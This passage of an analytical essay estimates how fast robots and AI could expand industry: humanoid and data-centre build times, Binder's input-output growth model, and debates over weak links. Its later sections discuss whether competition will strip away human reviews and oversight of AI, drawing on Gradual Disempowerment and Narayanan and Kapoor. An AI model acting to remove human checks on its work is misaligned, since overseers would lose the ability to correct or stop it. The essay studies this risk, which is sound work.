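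Weight is a poor measure of what a car factory can make, though. One reader replied to Todd that the flow of materials and parts limits a large factory's output more often than the factory itself does, which is why whole regions of suppliers grow up around car plants. He added that robots need much finer tolerances than cars and that each one has to be calibrated. He thought going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years, but gave no calculation for that figure. Denain and Rivière's work supports his point about parts. A billion humanoids a year would need six billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times current production.

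Floor space also suggests a lower number. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory needs about as much floor space per robot as a car factory needs per car. If so, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a twelfth of Todd's figure. That comparison relies on one company's hopes for one plant, and humanoids may well need less space because they are lighter than cars.

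The wartime records also offer little support for a five-year timeline. American synthetic rubber production grew the fastest of Denain and Rivière's examples. If humanoid production grew at that rate from about 55,000 in 2026, it would take more than six years to reach a billion.

Todd acknowledges that the expansion could take much longer. He calculates that going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years if carmakers couldn't convert their plants and production only doubled every year. He also guesses that a superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history. He and Denain and Rivière therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers, because his billion is an upper range for a world with very capable AI and theirs is an estimate for people working without it.

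### China's share

By Smart Analytics Global's count, Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of humanoid robots in early 2026, and Chinese customers bought more than 85%. So China's shorter building times matter most for humanoids, at least for now. China also installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025.

China dominates the production of some robot parts as much as it does that of finished robots. It has 90% of the world's capacity to make permanent magnets for motors, and 40% each for precision bearings and position sensors, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. The strongest of these magnets contain rare-earth metals, which let a small motor produce a lot of force for its weight. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Later that month Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production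 of Tesla's humanoid robot.

Chinese robot makers also depend on foreign suppliers. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Most leading Chinese humanoid makers rely on chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

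Governments can therefore slow a rival's robot production by withholding parts, but this gives the rival a reason to build its own factories. The United States now generally refuses new foreign-made models of advanced robots the radio authorisation they need to be imported or sold there. If robots suddenly became useful, American buyers might have to wait two years or more for new domestic factories, while Chinese buyers waited less than one. The rule would then delay the spread of robots in the United States but do little to slow it in China, whose manufacturers hardly need American customers.

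### AI data centres as a live test

Nobody has yet tried to build robots with unlimited money. Companies have come close to spending that freely on AI data centres, which received much of the $565 billion invested in data centres worldwide in 2025. These projects show how far money and urgency can shorten construction times.

The fastest well-documented large build is Colossus, an AI supercomputer with more than 100,000 advanced chips. Elon Musk's company xAI finished it in 122 days, while Epoch AI estimates that such projects usually take one to two years. As with Ford's conversion in Louisville, much of the speed came from using an existing building, in this case an empty appliance factory in Memphis. xAI also saved time by bringing in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid.

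Epoch AI expects such shortcuts to become harder as projects grow, because a larger project needs things that nobody has in stock. It estimates the following lead times, meaning the time from planning a project to having it in service:

| What the company must do | Typical investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
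| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, though Epoch AI says the true effect may be only about half as large. It gives the example of OpenAI, whose stock of computing hardware was worth more than $15 billion in mid-2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would get there around 2035. Part of the extra delay is financial, because investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and longer lead times delay those returns. A government that ignored returns could avoid that part of the delay.

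The largest sites show no sign of this slowdown yet. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracked 93 large AI data centres by satellite, and its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 estimates that their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Capacity therefore doubled about every seven months, close to the pace for humanoids. The figure probably exaggerates the industry's growth, because the agency chose sites that are large or expanding now, and companies ordered much of the equipment a year or more ago. Electricity use by all the world's data centres rose 17% in 2025.

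Queues for equipment have lengthened. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports slow grid connections and shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging, the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into one unit. It expects the shortages to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than local grids can support even at their peak, and the agency doubts that they will build all of it. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long as a power plant or a large data centre.

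According to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, an earlier IEA report from 2026 gave waiting times of five years for gas turbines, two to three years for transformers (which change the voltage of the supply), and one to two years for high-end memory. A company that can put up a building in four months gains little if it then waits five years for a turbine.

Developers have tried to avoid grid delays by generating power on site, as xAI did, but this has partly replaced those delays with a wait for gas turbines. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. These orders lengthen the wait for everyone who needs a turbine. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction when the IEA published its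 earlier report.

Turbine and transformer makers could shorten the queues by building more factories, but they have been reluctant because they would be left with plants they couldn't use if the AI boom ended. Some of the delay therefore comes from doubt about future demand, and buyers could reduce it by paying in advance or guaranteeing orders. The American government did something similar in the Second World War, when it paid for the synthetic rubber plants itself.

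Demand for AI surged between 2025 and 2026, but the IEA's central forecast for data-centre electricity use in 2030 hardly changed because supply problems cancelled out the extra demand (*Key questions on energy and AI*, 2026). The agency still expects consumption to double by 2030. Physical delays have slowed growth in the industry's electricity use to perhaps 15% a year, but they haven't stopped companies from building the largest AI sites very quickly with the equipment they can get.

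Robots themselves would add little to the demand for power. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's humanoid at about 0.3 kilowatts, so ten million running at once would need 3 gigawatts, less than a fifth of what the 93 AI sites already have. Making the robots' parts in factories and running the computers that control the robots could take much more power.

### Has AI itself made building faster?

Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve the design of projects, but it calls both ideas very speculative. Todd's factor of two to ten is also a guess. Neither offers a measured case of AI shortening design, permitting or building, so the evidence for a large speed-up is thin. Companies and public bodies have started to try, however. In April 2025, PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 American states, announced that it would use Google's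 AI tools to help process requests to connect to the grid.

Faster paperwork alone might not help much. Suppose a project needs six months of design and permits followed by 18 months of construction. An AI that did the first part ten times faster would cut the total from 24 months to about 18 and a half. If the project also had to wait five years for a turbine ordered on the first day, the AI would save no time at all. To shorten that wait, it would have to help the turbine maker produce more, or design a plant that didn't need the turbine.

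Companies also get faster by repeating the same job. The humanoid maker AgiBot says its first factory workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This is the company's own claim, and its forecasts have been optimistic. It expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but Counterpoint's figures imply only about 14,000 humanoids in the first nine months. If the setup times are right, people have already made this step about ten times faster, mostly by copying what worked the first time. An AI planning the copies would have to improve on the one to two weeks they already take.

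## How fast could a fully automated economy build more of itself?

Denain and Rivière's forecasts of robot production assume that people run the expansion. Under full automation, factories could build the robots that work in them, so the speed of expansion would depend mostly on how much machinery a factory needs and how much new machinery it can produce in a year.

### Two rough estimates of about a year

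In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to go through three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually machines built on an almost atomic scale replace the robots. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

One estimate is that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, once, before robots take over. This figure comes from multiplying three guesses. Coaching could make the average manual worker about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning could bring the average firm up to the level of the top firms, which are about three times as productive. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of people doing manual work. Together these give a twelvefold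 increase, which is rounded down to ten.

A tenfold increase in output looks too high, because it would need far more steel and electricity, which coaching can't supply. And if a top firm produces three times as much per worker, that may be because it owns better machines. Binder cites American data showing that a factory near the top of its industry produces only about 50% more than the average factory from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only part of that gap.

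For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots and other machines would take to double in number. One method compares the value factories produce each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Automated factories could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think would more than make up for the cost of the robots. They also think very capable AI managers could cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

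The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But its price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a new set of factories, so the factory cost per robot would be about ten times higher. Building quickly also costs more. For both reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise the doubling time to between one and two years. They then roughly halve it because AI would do the work of engineers and managers.

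The agreement between the two methods isn't very reassuring, because both reach a year only after large adjustments based on judgement. Davidson and Hadshar conclude at one point that the early doublings would take "a few years". Even that would be faster than the most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world, which took six years.

They also expect the doublings to speed up, since manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Based on the record of other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years. As a guide to how fast doubling could ultimately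 get, they point out that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

### What industries need from one another

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts, replaces most of these guesses with government statistics. It starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity and ore it takes to produce a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

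Binder uses the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which he divides into 398 industries. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. From these he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes.

A made-up economy with two industries and 100 identical machines shows how the calculation works. Each machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in the machine factory uses 10 tonnes a year to build one new machine. The economy grows fastest if it puts half its machines in each industry. Fifty machines then make 500 tonnes of steel, and the other fifty turn it into 50 new machines. If ten old machines wear out each year, the economy gains 40 machines, a growth rate of 0.4 a year.

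The economy would grow more slowly with a different split. If 80 machines made steel, they would make enough for 80 new machines, but the remaining 20 could build only 20 of them. Growth would fall to 0.1 a year.

For a real economy, the same reasoning leads to this equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces. A is a table of the materials industries use up per unit of output, such as the 10 tonnes of steel in each machine. B lists the equipment and buildings they need per unit of output, and D is the part of these they must replace each year. Binder solves for the growth rate, g, and the mix of industries that achieves it. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by g. For the two-industry economy, the doubling time is 1.7 years if new machines start work at once.

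Now suppose that each machine needs an operator and only 100 people live there. A 101st machine would stand idle, so nobody has a reason to build it. The economy replaces the ten machines that wear out and uses the other four fifths of its capacity for things that people consume, much as Binder says the American economy does.

The economy could grow again if it could build robots to operate the machines. If a robot took a tenth as much factory capacity to build as a machine and lasted as long, growth would be 0.35 a year instead of 0.4, because some of the capacity would go to building robots. Whether robots can do the job therefore matters much more than how much capacity it takes to build them.

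### How fast the real economy could double

| What Binder includes | Factories used as now | Factories running day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour that costs nothing | 0.61 a year (14 months) | 0.85 a year (10 months) |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
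| Plus consumption by people | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |

Each row adds to the one above, and the figures in brackets are doubling times. A growth rate of 0.56 means that output rises by about 75% over a year, because new capacity helps build more before the year ends. The right-hand column assumes what Binder calls emergency utilisation, in which factories run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. He thinks robots would run factories at least that hard. The last row uses one standard model of how much people choose to save, and its figures could easily be too high or too low.

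Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The robot in Davidson and Hadshar's example would take five months, mainly because it costs more. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, an economy with factories running day and night would still double in 18 months.

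But the amount of computing power AI needs to replace a worker is far more uncertain than this test suggests. Binder relies on an estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain, and its plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. On the central estimate, one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. Binder has accepted that growth could slow sharply if AI needed a thousand times more computing power, though he expects that such a high requirement would fall quickly.

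Energy is a bigger obstacle than metals. Building enough machinery to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. With power from nuclear plants or from solar panels and batteries, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.50, which means doubling about every year and a half before he adds construction lags. The 12 months in the table are therefore too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The solar figure is also optimistic, because it allows for only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was far too little after a reader objected.

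### Getting there from today's economy

These doubling times assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no real economy is close to that mix. In an economy growing as fast as possible, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States today, and construction would make up nearly 20%, compared with 5%.

Binder uses a simple formula to show how long the change might take. Investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The economy has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy does. This happens after T years:

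T = (1/g) · ln(1 + gκ/s)

Here g is the automated sector's growth rate, s is the share of the old economy's output that goes into it each year, κ (kappa) is the value of the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and ln is the natural logarithm. After t years, the automated sector's capital is (s/g)(e^(gt) − 1) times the old economy's yearly output. The economy has doubled when that multiple equals κ, and solving for t gives the formula.

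T is 4.7 years if g is 0.56, κ is 3 and s is 13%, roughly the share of American output that now goes into physical capital. If s is only 0.1%, T is about 13 years. Investing 130 times less makes T less than three times as long because the automated sector soon provides most of its own investment. A government that only discouraged investment in automated factories would therefore gain some years, but possibly not decades.

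Binder has also modelled the change across 71 industries, with the constraint that people never consume less than they do now. He measures progress mainly by energy output, since every industry needs energy and it is slow to expand. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small. With construction lags of half a year and half of all output reinvested, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If people reinvest only 30%, roughly today's savings rate by his measure, and construction lags last a year, the first doubling of energy output takes 6.7 years.

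But AI systems might need far less than a doubled economy if Cotra is right that millions of robots could sustain them with few human helpers. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million after factories have run day and night for about four years, which roughly matches Denain and Rivière's estimates. The simple formula also implies that after two years the automated sector could produce about 16% as much as the old economy, and nearly all of that output could be machinery.

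### Why construction lags slow growth but don't stop it

A half-built factory produces nothing, so a fast-growing economy pays a high price for waiting. Suppose an economy would grow at rate a if new machinery started work as soon as somebody made it. If it takes τ (tau) years longer, today's new capacity comes from what a smaller economy made τ years ago. The growth rate g then satisfies:

g = a · e^(−gτ)

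If a = 0.79, the economy doubles every 11 months with no lag, every 14 months with a half-year lag and every 22 months with a two-year lag. Even with a five-year lag, it doubles about every three years, because companies start building the next factories long before the earlier ones open.

Lags matter more as production improves. If every machine in the economy with the half-year lag became ten times as productive, the growth rate would rise only about fourfold, to 2.4 a year. An AI that invented much better machines would therefore gain much less than expected unless it could also put up buildings faster.

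The formula describes an economy that already has factories at every stage of construction, but none are under construction when the expansion begins. If a plant takes five years to build, it produces nothing during that time, however fast the economy grows later. Binder's 71-industry model accounts for this delay, which is one reason the first doubling in his model takes so much longer than the rest.

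He may still be too optimistic about the lags themselves. He counts only half of a factory's construction time, which is reasonable because builders are still adding materials just before it opens. He also expects robot crews working day and night to put up a large plant in three to six months. He leaves out waiting lists, such as the five-year wait for gas turbines, because they come from a shortage of factories rather than the time it takes to make a turbine. An economy that could build turbine factories quickly would clear the list, but anyone who needed a turbine in the first year would still have to wait, buy one from another customer or use a different source of power.

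### When the clock starts

All of these times start from the day AI and robots can do every necessary job, and much of the disagreement is about when, or whether, that day will come. Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. His forecast is compatible with Binder's calculation, because an economy in which people still do the other 95% has barely begun the process Binder describes. Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a forecast of slow growth may turn out to be right, but says that it would then be "a claim about technology rather than economics".

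In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". This seems fair, because the tables show what factories could do with unlimited workers but contain no evidence about when robots will be able to do jobs such as repairing a pump.

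Binder argues for his starting point elsewhere. He says today's AI systems are not close to AGI, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. But he thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also operate machines. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. So a simple gripper can do a lot if a capable mind controls it. In Arkhangelskiy's test, a person controlled a robot arm far better than AI did, which supports this. The test is weaker evidence about repairs inside a cramped machine, which Brooks and Lee worry about more.

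Binder also argues that slow diffusion hardly matters, calling a few years of it "a rounding error" because AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. But a few more years could give people trying to keep physical control twice as long between the technology's arrival and the first doubling of the economy.

Binder's model also assumes a planner who knows what every industry needs and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would make mistakes and might hesitate before building. On the other hand, the economy would probably have already moved some way towards automation and machine-making before the model's starting point. Binder mentions both effects but doesn't estimate either.

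The high rate of saving has some precedent, since China has invested around 40% of its output for about two decades. There would also be demand for the output, even without spending on weapons. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, or over three doublings.

### Could chips hold everything back?

An average over 71 industries can hide a shortage of one essential product. A reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips could be such a product, because they come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the physical capital needed, so the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more chip factories earlier. Data centres take up only about half a percent of output in his fastest-growing economy. But he said he had not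 studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

His reply works better later in the expansion than at the beginning. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. If the economy were doubling every year, chipmakers would have to start building about 22 times their existing capacity to meet demand four and a half years later. They could afford that if chips were cheap relative to everything else. However, a leading-edge factory started on the day of full automation would not open for about four years, however much was spent on it, unless AI found a way to build it faster. Until then, the world would have to rely on existing chips, factories already under construction and older designs that are easier to make.

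Whether that would be enough depends on how much computing power each robot needs. On Binder's central estimate, the 100,000 chips in xAI's original Colossus could replace about 1.6 million workers, so the world's existing AI chips could run a very large robot workforce. If an artificial worker needed 100 times as much computing power, the same site could replace only about 16,000 people, and chips could limit growth from the start. The reader thought the shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling. Nobody has published a calculation that settles the question.

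### Jobs that only people can do

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti make a more general version of the bottleneck argument. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which a lot of one can't fully make up for too little of another. The tasks that machines can't do are "weak links" that limit how much the whole chain can produce.

They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while people did the same amount of work on the rest. Output would rise by this factor:

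(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In this formula, s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is zero, nothing can replace a missing task. When it reaches one, the gain becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ and estimate that thinking work accounts for about a third of the American economy, so infinitely productive AI thinkers would raise output by less than 20%. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple. The result is therefore very sensitive to σ, which economists can measure only from past data.

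Binder replies that people would do more work on the remaining tasks as machines took over the others. If machines took over 19 of every 20 tasks, the people who had done them could move to the one that was left. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

Binder's answer holds even in the strictest version of the weak-links formula, where σ is zero. In that case, automating 95% of tasks adds nothing to output by itself. But if everyone then moves into the remaining 5%, 20 times as many people do each of those tasks, and output rises 20-fold. With σ at 0.3, automation alone raises output 3.6-fold, and moving the workers multiplies that by 20. However, Binder's answer depends on people being able to do the remaining jobs. A former accountant could probably learn to unload lorries with an AI giving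 instructions through an earpiece, but might not be able to replace a chip factory's most experienced engineer.

It also matters which jobs are left to people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with building factories, and a company could design a new factory so that robots can wire it. Jones and Tonetti are forecasting the value of everything an economy produces, including care and teaching, while Binder is estimating how much machinery and energy it could produce. Growth in the value of output could therefore stay moderate while the number of robots and weapons grew very fast.

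Binder's reply doesn't answer Jones and Tonetti's full forecast, because their larger model already lets workers change tasks. Growth is slow in that model because automation is slow. If machines keep improving as they have across the private sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% a year by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's response to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on automation coming sooner.

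Jones and Tonetti have no direct record of how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it, and they call this measurement "heroic". If they halve ChatGPT's rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) adds that their model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also has no category for digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

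Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when they assume that machines eventually do every task. Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth theory and similarly found that fully automated production would greatly raise growth, even if people still did all the research. So economists on both sides largely agree about what would happen after full automation, but disagree about how long full automation will take.

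Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring some of the dangers sooner, because damage to one essential link can stop the whole chain. For example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system long before robots could build a factory.

### What better technology could change

Binder's basic calculation assumes the production methods of 2017, some of which are poorly suited to robots. Companies choose machinery that saves labour because people are expensive. If robots were cheap, it might make sense to return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. He calculates that the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 as factories have installed more machinery per unit of output. He gets doubling times of four to eight months by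 combining old methods with buildings that have no offices and machines that don't need to last for decades. The economy would reach this pace only after changing its mix of industries, so growth would still start slowly.

Doubling in weeks would require new technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system whose parts last one year instead of the usual 25, so it needs very little material. In about ten days, it would generate the energy needed to make it, including its storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. After adding construction time and the factories that make the parts, he estimates that the system could double about every 16 days. The design depends on a form of solar cell, made with the light-absorbing material perovskite, that nobody yet manufactures on a large scale.

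With today's other technology, free energy would raise Binder's estimate of the economy's maximum growth rate only from about 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the new solar power system, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Unless someone finds a way to make robots and chips in weeks too, even his calculations put the first doubling of the economy several years after full automation. That estimate does not assume that full automation is near.

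## Will competition remove the human checks that cause delay?

Even robots that could do every job would have to wait if people insisted on approving designs or inspecting factories. Owners have little reason to remove these human bottlenecks while the work around them is slow, but they have more reason as that work speeds up.

### Why checks cost more when other work is fast

Suppose a company takes 100 hours to design and build a part, and people spend 10 of those hours reviewing it. Dropping the review would save only 10% of the time. If AI and robots cut the other 90 hours to 9, the whole job takes 19 hours, and the review takes up more than half of them. A rival that skipped the review would finish in 9 hours, less than half the time.

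| Speed of the other work | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 100 hours | 90 hours | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 19 hours | 9 hours | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 12.1 times faster |

The review takes 10 hours in every row, so a company with no rivals might not mind the delay. A company can also start other jobs while one waits for review. But if it does ten times as many jobs, it needs ten times as many reviewers, unless it shortens the reviews.

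Shorter reviews remove most of the pressure to drop human checks. If people checked only one part in ten, the review would average one hour per part and the job would take 10 hours instead of 19. Dropping even that hour of review would again save only 10%.

Faster work also reduces the time a review saves. Suppose a review takes 10 hours and catches a serious fault in one part in five, and a missed fault means redoing the other 90 hours of work. The review then saves 18 hours on average. Once the other work takes only 9 hours, the review still takes 10 but saves only 1.8 on average, so the company would save time by skipping it and letting the machines redo the work when a part fails.

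Competition gives companies a reason to remove human checks only if mistakes do no harm beyond lost time. An explosion at a chemical plant does the same damage however quickly somebody designed the plant. Competition should therefore remove checks on cheap, repeatable work first and on dangerous work last, as long as the company has to pay for the damage.

### Institutions that stop needing people

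Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to remove people from much more than review steps. They argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to those that let AI choose investments and suppliers, and may eventually go out of business. They expect governments to face the same pressure from rival governments. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

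Institutions serve people today partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions can't function without people. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and what those workers buy determines most of the rest of the economy's direction. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI did all this work, companies and governments would have much less reason to keep people content. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

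Attempts to fix the problem in one place may make it worse in another. If a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, people would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Companies may also stop training people for work they expect machines to take over. A check that the law still required could then become ineffective, because the engineers who could recognize a bad design would retire and nobody would replace them.

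Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that strict oversight would be a serious disadvantage, but don't measure how large. Its size depends on how often AI makes expensive mistakes that a person would have caught. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their paper and a similar paper, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stayed unreliable at even a few essential jobs, the people who did them would keep some bargaining power.

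### Places that compete for factories

Binder accepts that regulation will slow automation, but thinks the profits will be so large that some government will always allow it. If the United States gave up robot factories and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from developing or importing the technology.

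The faster economies grow, the further a delay puts a country behind its rivals. If output grows by 2% a year, a country that spends an extra six months on permits ends up about 1% behind an otherwise identical rival. If output doubles every year, the same delay leaves it 29% behind, and a two-year delay leaves it with a quarter of its rival's output.

Uber's self-driving car tests are a small example of a company moving to escape a rule. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended the tests.

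The ending fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than Binder's. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that governments have no obvious reason to compete by relaxing safety rules, because accidents mostly hurt people nearby. They compare AI with nuclear technology. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in the same way over nuclear power, where fear of accidents caused a backlash that held the industry back in many countries. They also note that American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens.

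This reasoning works well for taxis, which have to operate where their passengers live, but less well for robot factories. An unstaffed robot factory endangers few neighbours and can sell its products far away. Importing countries can set standards for the robots themselves, as the EU does for machinery, but those standards don't determine how many people work in the factory. Binder's argument is therefore strongest for the factories that matter most to an industrial explosion.

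### Do safer companies win?

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competition will either end the practice of having a person approve every action or reduce it to a rubber stamp. But they regard this practice as an extreme form of oversight, and they propose several less demanding ones.

Auditors could test a system before deployment and periodically afterward. Operators could monitor it and step in only when it behaved unexpectedly. Fail-safes could put a machine into a safe state when something went wrong, and circuit breakers could halt it when it crossed a set limit. Engineers could limit an AI system's access to what its job requires and make its actions reversible. Simpler, more reliable AI systems could monitor more capable ones.

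These methods largely avoid the problem in the review example, because people check the system instead of each job. An audit that takes 1,000 hours and covers 10,000 jobs adds six minutes to each. A competitor that skipped it would save about 1% of the time on a nine-hour job, too little to justify the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They admit that companies will always be tempted to remove the human steps between one AI task and the next, but they expect the cost of mistakes to keep people in charge in most markets.

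Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety records helped to cause the commercial results. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its permits and closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously poor safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much that would hurt the company.

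They also cite past races to the bottom, in which companies competed by cutting spending on safety. American clothing factories neglected fire safety, and meatpackers, steamboat operators, mining companies and early airlines took similar risks. Companies could do this because workers and customers suffered most of the harm, and customers couldn't easily tell which products were safe. The races ended when inspections, liability and labelling rules made companies bear the cost.

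This history is stronger evidence for regulation than for market forces. Steamboat boilers were killing Americans by the 1810s, but Congress passed only a weak safety law in 1838 and didn't pass an effective one until 1852. Officials may need to act much faster to end the next race. California's regulator also played a large part in Cruise's failure. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation in self-driving cars small but helpful, yet they also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence.

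Four companies are too few to establish that safety helps a company commercially. Tesla has kept expanding its robotaxi service despite the large jury award against it, though its driverless fleet is still much smaller than Waymo's.

Waymo's success also does little to show that markets keep people in charge, because Waymo succeeded by removing the driver. Uber's fatal crash happened while the employee behind the wheel was watching a television programme on her phone, and Uber had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one. In a market that rewards safety, companies will keep human checks only where they make the product safer, and will remove them if machines do better without them.

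Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample of their own. Social media companies have competed to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, partly because of pressure from TikTok, and neither customers nor regulators have done much to stop them. A car crash has an obvious cause, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to society. The gradual loss of physical control looks more like the social media case, because nobody gets hurt on the day a company removes the last person who could have stopped a production line.

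### What has happened to human checks in civilian work

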